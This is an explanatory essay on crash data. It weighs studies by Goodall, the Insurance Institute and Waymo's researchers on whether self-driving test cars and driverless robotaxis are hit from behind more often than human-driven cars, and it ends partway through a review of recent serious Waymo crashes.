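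By March 2017, there were 26 crash reports involving self-driving test cars in California. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) calculated a rate of 23.8 crashes per million miles for these cars, compared with 2.0 for human drivers. The human figure came from national crash statistics, which leave out most minor bumps. The self-driving figure included four crashes that happened while a human was driving, including one in which a Nissan's driver ran into the car ahead on Highway 101. Without those four, the rate is still about 20, so the difference in reporting affects the comparison much more.

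Favarò and colleagues found that 62% of the test cars' crashes were rear-end, compared with about 30% for conventional cars. They warned that the higher share didn't necessarily mean twice the risk, but in their conclusion they still described rear-end collisions as "happening with a frequency that doubles" that of human drivers.

By comparing rates directly, Teoh and Kidd's *Rage against the machine?* (2017) gave the first good evidence that self-driving test cars were hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Google's test cars were hit from behind 7.1 times per million miles (95% confidence interval 3.9–11.9), compared with 2.7 times (2.1–3.3) for human drivers whose cars carried cameras and sensors. This was true even though Google's cars had only about a third as many crashes of all kinds, 9.7 per million miles against 27.6.

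Goodall (2021) writes in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that the study had two weaknesses: it covered only Google, and it did not correct for the ages of the human drivers, too many of whom were very young or old. The study also compared Google's cars, which drove mostly around Mountain View, with human driving on all kinds of roads.

### Goodall's study

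Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council read 256 California crash reports from every company that had filed one. The reports covered October 2014 to March 10, 2020, just before the pandemic suspended testing. For each crash, he recorded whether the software was driving, whether the car had stopped, and whether another vehicle had hit it from behind.

The question of who was driving required some judgment. In 31 of the 88 crashes that companies had marked as manual, the written description showed that the software had been driving until just before the impact. Often the car was already stationary when the test driver took over, and it stayed there until someone hit it. Goodall counted these as autonomous, as earlier researchers had. Counted this way, 73% of autonomous-mode crashes were hits from behind, 122 in all, including 18 of these late handovers. (The published rates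 correspond to about 113 crashes in 6.5 million miles, probably because the mileage reports ended in November 2019.)

Goodall also tried to grade the crashes by severity but gave up. One reason was the sensor costs. Another was that a complaint of neck pain the next day could put a crash with no damage in the top category. The final rates therefore count every contact equally.

#### The human drivers

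For the human rate, Goodall used SHRP 2, the recordings of everyday driving that Markkula and colleagues used to study reaction times. The participants drove 33.6 million miles. According to *Crashing Left vs. Right*, the project defined a crash as any contact with another object, so its crashes could include bumps that nobody would report to the police.

Drivers aged 16 to 24 made up 37% of participants but only 12% of licensed American drivers, while those aged 40 to 54 made up 12% of participants and 28% of licensed drivers. Goodall corrected for this imbalance with weights from *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016). Each age group's weight is its share of licensed drivers divided by its share of participants, which gives 0.32 (12 ÷ 37) for the younger group and 2.33 (28 ÷ 12) for the older one. Goodall multiplied each group's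 crashes and miles by its weight before adding them up.

Weighting lowered the human rate for crashes of all kinds from 26.8 to 20.2 per million miles, as expected, since young and old drivers have more crashes. But Goodall's weighted struck rate was 3.6, higher than the unweighted 2.7 in Teoh and Kidd's study. This is likely because being rear-ended depends less on a driver's skill than on how much time they spend in traffic. Goodall also included hits from behind that followed another collision, which would raise the figure a little. The newer human rate gives less support to the claim that self-driving cars are hit more often.

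Other vehicles still hit the test cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven cars, at 17.2 times per million miles (14.2–20.7) compared with 3.6 (3.0–4.3). Leaving out the late handovers lowers the test cars' rate to 14.5 (11.7–17.7), which is about four times the human rate, a difference too large for chance to explain.

Unequal detection might explain a little of the difference. The project found crashes through a car's motion sensors or when the driver pressed a button, so it may have missed very light taps on stationary cars. Companies testing self-driving cars reported even those. Favarò and colleagues list two from 2015 in which another vehicle touched a stopped Google car and neither was damaged.

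### Matching the surroundings

Human drivers' risk of being rear-ended varies widely with where they drive. SHRP 2 analysts used video to classify the surroundings of each crash and of randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. Goodall assumed that each type of area's share of the random moments matched its share of miles driven. On that assumption, human drivers were struck from behind 0.6 times per million miles in moderately dense residential areas, 1.5 times on interstates and similar highways, and 7.6 times in business or industrial areas. The highest of these rates is more than 12 times the lowest, a larger gap than the one between test cars and humans.

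Waymo and Cruise did not publish where they tested, so Goodall inferred it from where their cars crashed. Nearly all of Cruise's crashes were in downtown San Francisco, while most of Waymo's were along commercial streets around suburban Mountain View.

| | Struck rate per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business or industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
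| Waymo, mostly Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Cruise, mostly downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |

In a poster on the same study, Goodall put Waymo's rate at 1.4 times the human rate in business and industrial areas, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because there were so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from slightly below the human rate to nearly twice as high.

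Cruise's rate was 6.6 times the human urban rate, and the intervals don't come close to overlapping. But the human figure is based on fewer than five weighted crashes in roughly 0.7 million miles, and Goodall, who looked briefly at the footage, thought the "urban" streets were less dense than San Francisco's. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said its cars had 39 times as many interactions with other road users in San Francisco as in suburban Phoenix.

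The streets alone could explain Cruise's rate only if human drivers in downtown San Francisco were rear-ended about 12 times as often as the average American driver. That seems high, since the rate in business areas is only about twice the average. But nobody had good data on minor crashes among human drivers in the city, and Goodall could not rule out the streets as the whole explanation.

The test drivers may also have contributed. About a quarter of Cruise's hits from behind came just after a human had taken over from the software. Excluding all such crashes lowers Cruise's rate from 43.6 to 33.1, but Waymo's only from 10.4 to 10.2.

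Goodall found no clear trend in the rate over time, though one might expect it to have fallen as the software improved if the software was to blame. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which analyzed 168 California crashes from the same period, reports that 43% of them happened in 2019, when companies drove 43% of the test miles. But the companies may have moved to harder streets as their software got better, which would hide any improvement.

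### Were the cars stopped or moving?

Critics had suggested that the test cars braked too abruptly or stopped where human drivers would not, such as by coming to a full stop before turning right on red. Goodall tried to separate these explanations by checking whether the cars were moving when they were hit, because abrupt braking should lead to more hits on moving cars and unexpected stops to more hits on stationary ones.

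Other vehicles hit stationary test cars from behind 8.9 times per million miles (6.7–11.4), compared with 1.8 times (1.1–2.7) for stationary human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. For moving cars, the rates were 8.4 for test cars and 6.5 for human-driven cars, which was not a significant difference. Goodall inferred that if the test cars' behavior contributed to these crashes, it was probably because of when and where they stopped rather than how hard they braked.

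This would fit the popular theory that robotaxis get hit because they follow the law, since making a full stop at a stop sign affects where a car stops. It would also mean gentler braking wouldn't help much. Goodall noted that many of the test cars were turning right when hit, but SHRP 2 had no human crash rate for right turns on red to compare them with.

#### Waymo and Cruise had opposite patterns

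The two main companies differed greatly, which the combined figures don't show. Waymo's cars were stopped in 37 of their 47 hits from behind, compared with only 20 of 67 for Cruise's. Applying these proportions to each company's overall rate gives the approximate figures below.

| | Hit while stopped, per million miles | Hit while moving, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All test cars | 8.9 | 8.4 |
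| Waymo | about 8 | about 2 |
| Human drivers, business or industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Cruise | about 13 | about 31 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 0 | 6.9 |

Moving self-driving cars showed no overall difference from moving human-driven cars because the average combined one company well below the human rate with another, Cruise, far above it. In urban areas, other vehicles rear-ended moving Cruise cars more than four times as often as moving human-driven cars. Goodall's inference therefore doesn't hold for Cruise, whose braking may well have been part of the problem. NHTSA's later investigation of Cruise is consistent with this, though San Francisco's traffic could also have produced many of these crashes.

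The inference fits Waymo much better. Its cars seem to have been hit less often than human-driven ones while moving and more than four times as often while stopped. But that pattern has other possible explanations.

#### A car that brakes hard soon becomes a stopped car

A car that has just braked to a halt counts as stopped, even if hard braking caused the crash. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 mph, the lead car makes an emergency stop and has been stationary for about 0.4 seconds when a surprised driver, following 1.2 seconds behind, hits it. A crash report could accurately describe the lead car as stopped, and Goodall's method would then treat the crash as evidence about where the car stopped instead of how hard it braked.

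The opposite can happen too. In April 2015, a test car edging forward to turn right on red stopped again for cross traffic. It was just starting to move when the car behind hit it. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala, 2020) lists this crash under "moving", although the car's second stop is the obvious thing that might have surprised the driver behind.

Accounts of the same crash can also disagree. On August 20, 2015, a Google Lexus began braking for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and its test driver decided to brake harder. According to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Accidents Show Computers are Superior Drivers* (2015), a driver changing lanes hit the Lexus when it stopped, but in Favarò and colleagues' table the Lexus was still moving.

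If Waymo's cars came to a full stop sooner than human drivers do, some crashes would shift from the "moving" column to the "stopped" column without changing the total. Waymo's total was not significantly different from the human total, so this could explain much of its pattern.

*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) gives another reason not to dismiss braking as a factor. Among crashes involving test cars in autonomous mode, the odds that the crash was rear-end were 49% higher when the test car was decelerating. This is only weak evidence against Goodall's inference, because it compares types of crash rather than rates per mile, and slowing down makes any car more likely to be hit from behind.

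#### Miles don't measure stops

A stationary car covers no distance, so miles are a poor measure of how often it could be hit while stopped. The number of stops, or the time spent stopped, would be better. Suppose that any car has a 1 in 500,000 chance of being hit each time it stops (an invented figure). On average, a car that stops once a mile would be hit twice per million miles, and one that stops four times a mile would be hit eight times. Those rates are close to the real ones for human drivers in business areas and for Waymo, respectively, but in this example the difference comes entirely from how often the cars stop.

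Waymo's cars probably did not stop four times as often as human drivers in similar areas. But the areas were only loosely matched. SHRP 2 analysts generally labeled a road "business/industrial" if any commercial building was visible, so the label could include fast roads with few traffic lights. Differences in how often the cars stopped could therefore explain some of the gap.

The human counts are also small. The rate of 1.8 for stopped cars comes from about 20 weighted crashes, and light taps the sensors missed would make it too low. The urban rate of zero means very little, since its confidence interval goes up to 5.4. For Waymo, unexpected stops remain a plausible explanation, but Goodall's data can't separate them from hard braking or stopping more often.

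Most of the crashes counted in these rates were minor. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* looked at 14 crashes of Google's cars up to August 2016. In nine of them, another vehicle rear-ended a stationary Google car. The other vehicle was going 7.5 mph on average. Many bumps like these would not be police-reportable, the standard Teoh and colleagues used when they estimated that Waymo's driverless cars were struck at a lower rate than human drivers.

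## Are today's driverless robotaxis hit from behind more often?

Other vehicles probably hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, at least in crashes serious enough to be reported to the police. In crashes with a reported injury, the rate looks close to that for human-driven cars, and in Phoenix it has been higher. Nearly all the evidence is about Waymo because other companies publish too little mileage data.

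### Thirteen crashes in 50 million miles

The most direct evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles, and the human drivers about 222 billion.

The researchers started with 736 crashes from all companies, with and without test drivers, and read the operator's written account of each one. They recorded what type of crash it was, whether the self-driving car did the hitting, and whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police (yes, maybe or no). At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't.

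They kept the uncertain cases, which biases the comparison against the robotaxis. Even so, only 159 of the 736 crashes (22%) remained, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

These are the results for front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles.

| | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
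|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 13 | about 22 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | about 22 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |

The human rate is the same in both rows because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

The study's abstract gives the rate ratio of 0.60 as "40% lower" but leaves out the interval, which runs from about a third of the human rate to slightly above it. The result therefore narrowly fails to rule out that Waymo's cars are hit as often as human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars had kept being hit at the same rate, 15 crashes in 58 million miles would have been enough to bring the whole interval below 1. The study found a lower rate for Waymo but didn't prove a reduction.

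The other row shows a much clearer difference. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead about a tenth as often as human drivers do, and even the top of the interval is far below 1.

The 0.60 ratio also leaves out pile-ups. Waymo was in four front-to-rear crashes with three or more vehicles; at the human rate, it would have been in about 20. The study doesn't report how many of the four involved a Waymo being hit from behind. In a simple three-car chain, two of the three cars are hit from behind, so a car would be hit from behind in about 13 of the 20 expected crashes. Even if the Waymo was hit from behind in all four of its pile-ups, the totals would be 17 hits against about 35 expected, a ratio just under 0.5. This rough calculation suggests that leaving out the pile-ups did not make Waymo look better than it should.

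#### How much depends on the coding

Across all companies, the researchers classified 262 crashes as front-to-rear and judged 209 of them too minor to report. If they were wrong about one in ten of those 209, they should have counted about 40% more rear-end crashes. The same correction would raise Waymo's count from 13 to 18 and give a ratio of about 0.8.

This judgment especially affects the count of hits on stationary cars. The researchers counted only 14% of crashes in which the self-driving car was stopped, compared with 43% of those in which it was going 11 to 44 mph. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Most people would not call the police about such a minor bump, but there is no sharp line between these bumps and the ones they would call about.

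Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. This is the right pattern. The researchers also took it as a hint that they had counted too many crashes rather than too few, which is harder to accept. Sixteen percent of the 577 crashes they rejected is about 92, so the police were involved in roughly 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers kept. (Officers can turn up without writing a report, so the true number of police-reported crashes could still be lower.)

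Operators' written accounts of crashes often leave out the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person test to federal crash reports. Among 512 crashes whose forms listed a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police. People reading the same accounts would have the same trouble.

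Human drivers don't report every crash, which skews the comparison in the other direction by making the robotaxis look worse. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking what people would do rather than what the law requires. It is unclear whether they allowed for too much underreporting or too little.

### Injury crashes and the Phoenix result

Waymo's own researchers count crashes with a definite outcome, such as an injury or a deployed airbag, so that they don't have to judge which crashes people would report. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. Front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury were 28% less frequent than the human benchmark, but the difference was not statistically significant.

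That figure combines crashes in which the Waymo hit someone with crashes in which someone hit the Waymo. Kusano and colleagues separated them in supplementary results. Waymo's cars hit others less often than human drivers did, but in Phoenix they were struck in significantly more injury crashes than the benchmark predicted.

This is the strongest evidence that driverless cars are hit from behind more often, and it comes from the company with the most reason to want a different result. It still calls for some caution, because with eleven crash types, several cities and several outcomes, a few comparisons will look significant by chance. But this one is harder to dismiss as chance, because critics had predicted it years earlier, when Goodall found that other vehicles hit test cars from behind far more often than they hit human-driven cars.

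### Why a combined figure can mislead

Waymo has since published figures through June 2026, by which time its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles. They had been in 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 169, so Waymo had 48% fewer. For front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the figures were 34 and 57, or 41% fewer. Both reductions are statistically significant. (Waymo's count of injury crashes six months earlier was 57 against 102 expected, a slightly smaller reduction of 44%.)

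Although Waymo's cars had about half as many of these crashes as expected from human drivers, they may be hit from behind about as often. In about half of the 169 injury crashes expected from human drivers, or roughly 85, the human-driven car would be hit from behind. In the rest, it would hit the car ahead. If Waymo's cars almost never hit the car ahead, nearly all of their 88 crashes must be hits from behind, which is close to the number expected for human-driven cars.

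The gap between Waymo's rate of being hit from behind and the human rate depends on what share of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes were hits from behind. Waymo's published summary doesn't count those hits separately, but Teoh and colleagues did for their smaller set, in which Waymo was struck in 13 of 15 two-vehicle crashes, or 87%. The table below gives rough estimates using that share and two extremes.

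| Assumed share of Waymo's crashes that were hits from behind | Injury crashes: hits from behind (about 85 expected) | Rate ratio | Airbag crashes: hits from behind (about 29 expected) | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as for human drivers | 44 | 0.5 | 17 | 0.6 |
| 87%, as in the Insurance Institute's data | 76 | 0.9 | 29 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 88 | 1.0 | 34 | 1.2 |

The middle row is the most believable. With counts this small, chance alone could put the injury ratio anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.1, and the airbag ratio from 0.7 to 1.5. Based on Waymo's figures, its cars most likely have fewer rear-end crashes entirely because they hit other vehicles from behind less often, while other drivers hit them from behind about as often as they hit any other vehicle.

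The injury figures would give a struck ratio of 0.60 only if as few as 58% of Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes were hits from behind. Nothing in the other data suggests a share that low. The injury figures are less favorable to Waymo than the Insurance Institute's result, and the way Waymo grouped its crashes doesn't fully explain the difference.

The same data provide a real example of a high share without a high rate. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, largely because Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected.

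Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that sudden braking could cause between other cars, because it counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo brakes and the car behind it stops in time but is hit by a third car, the crash isn't counted. This is fair to both sides, because police records don't count an untouched human-driven car either. But if Waymos set off many such crashes, the comparison wouldn't show it.

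### Why the two measures disagree

The studies by the Insurance Institute and by Waymo's researchers mostly cover the same driving. Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from the paper by Kusano and colleagues, so about 50 million of that paper's 56.7 million miles are in both studies. Newer software or a different season therefore can't explain much of the disagreement between them. It must come mainly from which crashes each team counted and which human drivers it used for comparison.

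#### What counts as a crash

Suppose a car bumps a driverless Waymo at a light in Phoenix. The car's driver mentions a sore neck, exchanges details with Waymo's support staff and drives home. Waymo reports a minor injury to the regulator, and its data list the crash as an injury crash. Teoh and colleagues would probably have left it out, because a driver who mentions pain and then goes home is unlikely to have involved the police.

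Crashes like this one are common among rear-end crashes, which often injure necks but seldom cause visible harm. If Waymo's excess crashes are of this kind, an injury count would include them, but a count of police-reportable crashes would miss many. People may also be more likely to mention a sore neck after a crash with a large company's robotaxi than after one with a neighbor, though nobody has measured this.

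#### The correction for unreported injuries

Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury-crash rate by 47%. Without this correction, the number of expected crashes would fall from 169 to 115, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 48% to 23%. In the rough calculation above, the ratio for hits from behind would rise from 0.9 to 1.3.

The human rate clearly needs some correction for unreported crashes, but the 32% covers injury crashes of every kind. If people fail to report sore necks from rear-end crashes more often than that, the true human rate is higher than the corrected one, and Waymo's ratio is lower. The airbag figures are uncorrected because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported.

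#### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, but about half of the driverless Waymos in the 64 crashes the Insurance Institute studied were empty. Jang found a reported injury in 44% of the more serious driverless crashes when the robotaxi had passengers and in 14% when it had none.

This matters more for hits from behind than for most other crashes, because the people in the struck car are often the ones who get hurt. An impact that would have given a human driver whiplash may injure nobody if it hits an empty Waymo. The injury figures therefore understate how often Waymo's cars are hit compared with human-driven cars. The airbag figures don't have this problem because, as Waymo points out, its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. They also show the smallest gap between how often Waymo's cars and human-driven cars are hit.

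#### Which streets, and which human drivers

The two teams also drew their human benchmarks from different areas. Teoh and colleagues used each city's whole urbanized area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places where driverless Waymos did not operate at the time. Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The next table compares the two benchmarks for injury crashes of all types, with the 32% correction applied to the Insurance Institute's rates.

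| | Insurance Institute's human rate, per million miles | The same rate with the correction | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.6 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.1 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.9 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly. In San Francisco, Waymo's is about 3.6 times as high. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because downtown San Francisco is much harder to drive in than a suburb across the bay, and the human drivers in Goodall's data were rear-ended far more often in busy areas than in quiet ones. But with a gap this large, the San Francisco result depends heavily on which streets the benchmark represents.

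The San Francisco benchmark also affects the combined results, because the San Francisco area accounts for 30% of Waymo's driverless miles but over half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Waymo's own injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If the benchmark is too high, the reduction for all cities together is overstated, and the struck ratio of 0.9 should be higher.

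This doubt matters least in Phoenix, where both teams arrive at the same human rate, so the increase there is a little more credible. Phoenix also supplied 28 million of the Insurance Institute's 50 million miles, so driving in other cities can't fully explain the Institute's lower struck rate. Arizona's reporting rules may explain part of the contrast. Drivers there must report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so Phoenix's police records should include more minor human crashes. Those extra crashes raise the human rate in a count of all reported crashes, but not in a count of injuries.

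Neither team compared Waymo with human taxi drivers, who also often pull over and wait in busy streets. Waymo says such a comparison could be informative, but there is no public data on taxi or ride-hailing crashes and mileage. Both comparisons also exclude freeways, where an unexpected hard stop would do the most damage, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

Until June 2025, Waymo also compared all its crashes that caused any damage or injury, however small, with an estimate for human drivers. Waymo (2025) dropped that comparison when the federal threshold changed, because no human data follow the same uneven rule for minor hits. Waymo had always considered this benchmark its least trustworthy, with good reason. But no comparison with human drivers now includes the bumps that critics complain about most.

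### What the striking-to-struck ratio can show

One way around the missing mileage is quasi-induced exposure, which traffic researchers developed for groups of drivers whose mileage nobody knows.

If a group's mileage is unknown, the number of times its cars are struck from behind can be used instead. The driver in front usually has little influence over who gets hit in a rear-end crash, so the struck cars are something like a random sample of the cars on the road. For example, if 10% of struck cars are red, red cars probably do about 10% of the driving. If they also make up 20% of striking cars, they run into others at twice the average rate.

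The ratio of a group's striking crashes to its struck crashes is 2 if the group hits others twice as often as others hit it. For all human drivers together, the ratio has to be 1, since each two-car crash adds one to both counts.

Jang applied the method to driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, using only those with at least a suspected minor injury, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle. The ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning that robotaxis hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Teoh and colleagues' counts of 2 and 13 give a similar ratio of 0.15, which is expected because the two studies used largely the same reports.

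Jang addressed a problem that affects any study of these crashes, which is that a tow is weak evidence of serious damage. Companies collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. In the federal data through August 2026, the robotaxi was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in just 159. When Jang changed the definition of a serious crash, the ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150.

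The other problem is that companies write the accounts. In 26 crashes, the form's record of which parts of the vehicles touched showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. Using the written accounts, the language model classified only 7 of those crashes that way, even though it had been instructed to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the recorded contact points. Those points also support the Insurance Institute's result, because its researchers used the written accounts to decide who hit whom, and the contact points give much the same answer.

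#### Why the ratio can't reveal the struck rate

A ratio as low as 0.121 can mean that robotaxis rarely hit others, are often hit, or both, so it doesn't by itself show that they are hit unusually often. In this invented example, each fleet drives 100 million miles.

| | Hits the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven fleet | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Robotaxi fleet C | 5 | 40 | 0.13 |
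| Robotaxi fleet D | 2.5 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Robotaxi fleet E | 10 | 80 | 0.13 |

Fleet C is hit as often as the human-driven fleet, fleet D half as often and fleet E twice as often, yet all three have the same ratio. The method uses being hit as a stand-in for distance driven, so it has to assume that robotaxis are hit in proportion to how much they drive, which the frequency claim disputes.

If abrupt braking causes robotaxis to be hit from behind more often, the assumption fails and the ratio overstates how well they avoid hitting the car ahead. Jang points this out and looks for signs of it by comparing how often the vehicles were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52.1% of the robotaxis were stationary, compared with 64.6% of human-driven vehicles. In some other types of crash, robotaxis were stationary far more often than human-driven vehicles. Since that pattern was absent in rear-end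 crashes, Jang concludes that the data don't show this bias for rear-end crashes.

That is true but only weakly reassuring. As with Goodall's test cars, unexpected stops would raise the stationary share and abrupt braking could lower it, so a fleet that did both could have an ordinary share. The comparison does suggest that being hit while stationary is not peculiar to today's driverless cars, although it seemed peculiar to Waymo's early test fleet. However, Jang's crashes were also more serious than most of the test fleet's.

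### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese companies

Cruise ran the only other large driverless service in the data up to 2024. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars, nearly all of them in 2023 and most in San Francisco. Seven (17%) were front-to-rear, compared with 30% of Waymo's. But side-on collisions made up more of Cruise's total, and the researchers had no mileage from which to calculate a rate, so the lower share doesn't mean that Cruise was hit from behind less often. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

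When Jang left out Waymo, the striking-to-struck ratio was 0.143, close to the figure for all companies. Most of the remaining crashes were Cruise's. The interval for this ratio runs from 0 to 0.45, so other vehicles probably hit these robotaxis more often than the robotaxis hit them, but how much more often is uncertain. Like the main ratio, this one doesn't measure how often the robotaxis were hit per mile.

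Teoh and colleagues' data included 53 Zoox crashes, 10 of which they judged possibly reportable. Zoox filed none of them as driverless, so they are evidence about test cars and don't show whether people hit a driverless Zoox robotaxi more or less often than an ordinary car.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period covered by both studies' comparisons with human drivers. The federal reporting threshold changed within days of the launch, so minor hits on Tesla's robotaxis need not appear in the federal data. Comparing Tesla's reported crashes with Waymo's record from before the change would make Tesla's robotaxis seem to be hit less often than they are.

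Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where the American order doesn't apply, so these counts don't include their crashes. Judging whether the taxis are hit unusually often in Wuhan or Beijing would require a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets. The Phoenix and San Francisco figures differ so much from each other that they give little idea of what that benchmark would be.

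## Does the robotaxi's own driving cause these crashes?

Unexpected braking by robotaxis causes some of these crashes, but probably a minority. In most published crash descriptions, the robotaxi had stopped or was slowing for a light, a sign or other traffic, as nearly any human driver would have.

If surprising braking causes these crashes, they should happen within seconds of the braking. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 mph, the surprised driver hits the robotaxi a little over two seconds after it starts to brake. If instead the drivers behind are speeding, drunk or looking at their phones, many of the robotaxis they hit should have been stopped at a red light long enough for anyone watching the road to have seen them.

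A robotaxi that has waited at a light for 20 seconds can't have surprised the driver behind by braking. But when a robotaxi is hit two seconds after braking hard, the braking may have surprised the driver behind, or that driver may have been looking at a phone. The number of crashes soon after braking is therefore an upper limit on how many happened because the braking surprised the driver behind.

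This test only works in places where people expect cars to stop. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but after more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nobody hit the Waymo, so the crash doesn't count toward its struck rate, but the Waymo's stop clearly contributed. The stop is also a poor example of lawful driving, since drivers aren't supposed to stop there.

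### Waymo's account of its early driving

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact Waymo's cars had in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Nearly all of the driving was testing in 2019, and only 65,000 miles were driverless. The researchers, who all worked at Waymo, simulated what would have happened if the software had kept driving when a test driver took over. Other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind 14 times on the road and once in simulation.

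In eight of the 15 cases, the Waymo was traveling straight and had stopped or was gradually slowing for traffic or a traffic control such as a light. Six had already stopped. One of the two still slowing was the only driverless car in the set to have a collision, and the impact set off an airbag in the car that hit it.

Four Waymos were stopped or almost stopped at right turns, waiting for cross traffic to clear. Two were moving at a constant speed. One had slowed for a speed bump, and the other was driving at the speed limit when a car going 57 mph in a 35 mph zone ran into it. In the simulated case, the Waymo braked almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn, and the car behind hit it at an estimated 16 mph.

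The robotaxi's driving is easy to rule out as a cause of the crash with the speeding driver and most of the six crashes in which the robotaxi was stopped. The left-turn crash best fits the explanation that robotaxis surprise the drivers behind them. Schwall and colleagues attribute it to the following car's speed and distance, which left its driver unable to respond when the Waymo braked. Someone at another company might have written that the Waymo braked too hard in the middle of an intersection. Schwall and colleagues don't explain why it braked, so we can't tell which description is fairer.

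The robotaxi's driving may or may not have contributed to the right-turn crashes. A driver looking left for a gap could hit any car that hesitates, and the paper doesn't compare how often robotaxis and human drivers hesitate there. Waymo did admit that its cars may have stopped in a way people didn't expect in three other events, one real and two simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into the side of a Waymo that had just stopped.

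The simulations were meant to identify crashes that test drivers had prevented. To explain the method, Schwall and colleagues imagine a Waymo slowing for a pedestrian who, as the test driver can see, isn't going to cross. The test driver takes over and resumes speed, so the car behind never has to react. Although the simulations covered this kind of mismatch between the robotaxi and a human driver, they added only one crash in which a Waymo was hit from behind. But each simulated following driver responded in one fixed way, while some real drivers would have been looking elsewhere, so the true number could be higher.

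A larger set of California reports has a similar mix. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, classified 322 crashes in autonomous mode between April 2018 and January 2024. In 105 (55%) of the 191 rear-end crashes, the lead vehicle had stopped, and in 35 (18%) it was slowing. In another 38 (20%), the following driver was making a maneuver such as changing lanes or overtaking. Those drivers may have been watching another lane instead of the car ahead, which would be a different cause from surprise at its braking or ordinary inattention.

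### The most serious recent crashes

The newsletter Understanding AI has repeatedly reviewed the crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars that injured someone or set off an airbag. It found 45 between mid-February and mid-August 2025. In 19 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from behind. In seven more, another vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind, though five of those Waymos were creeping toward an intersection at less than 3 mph.

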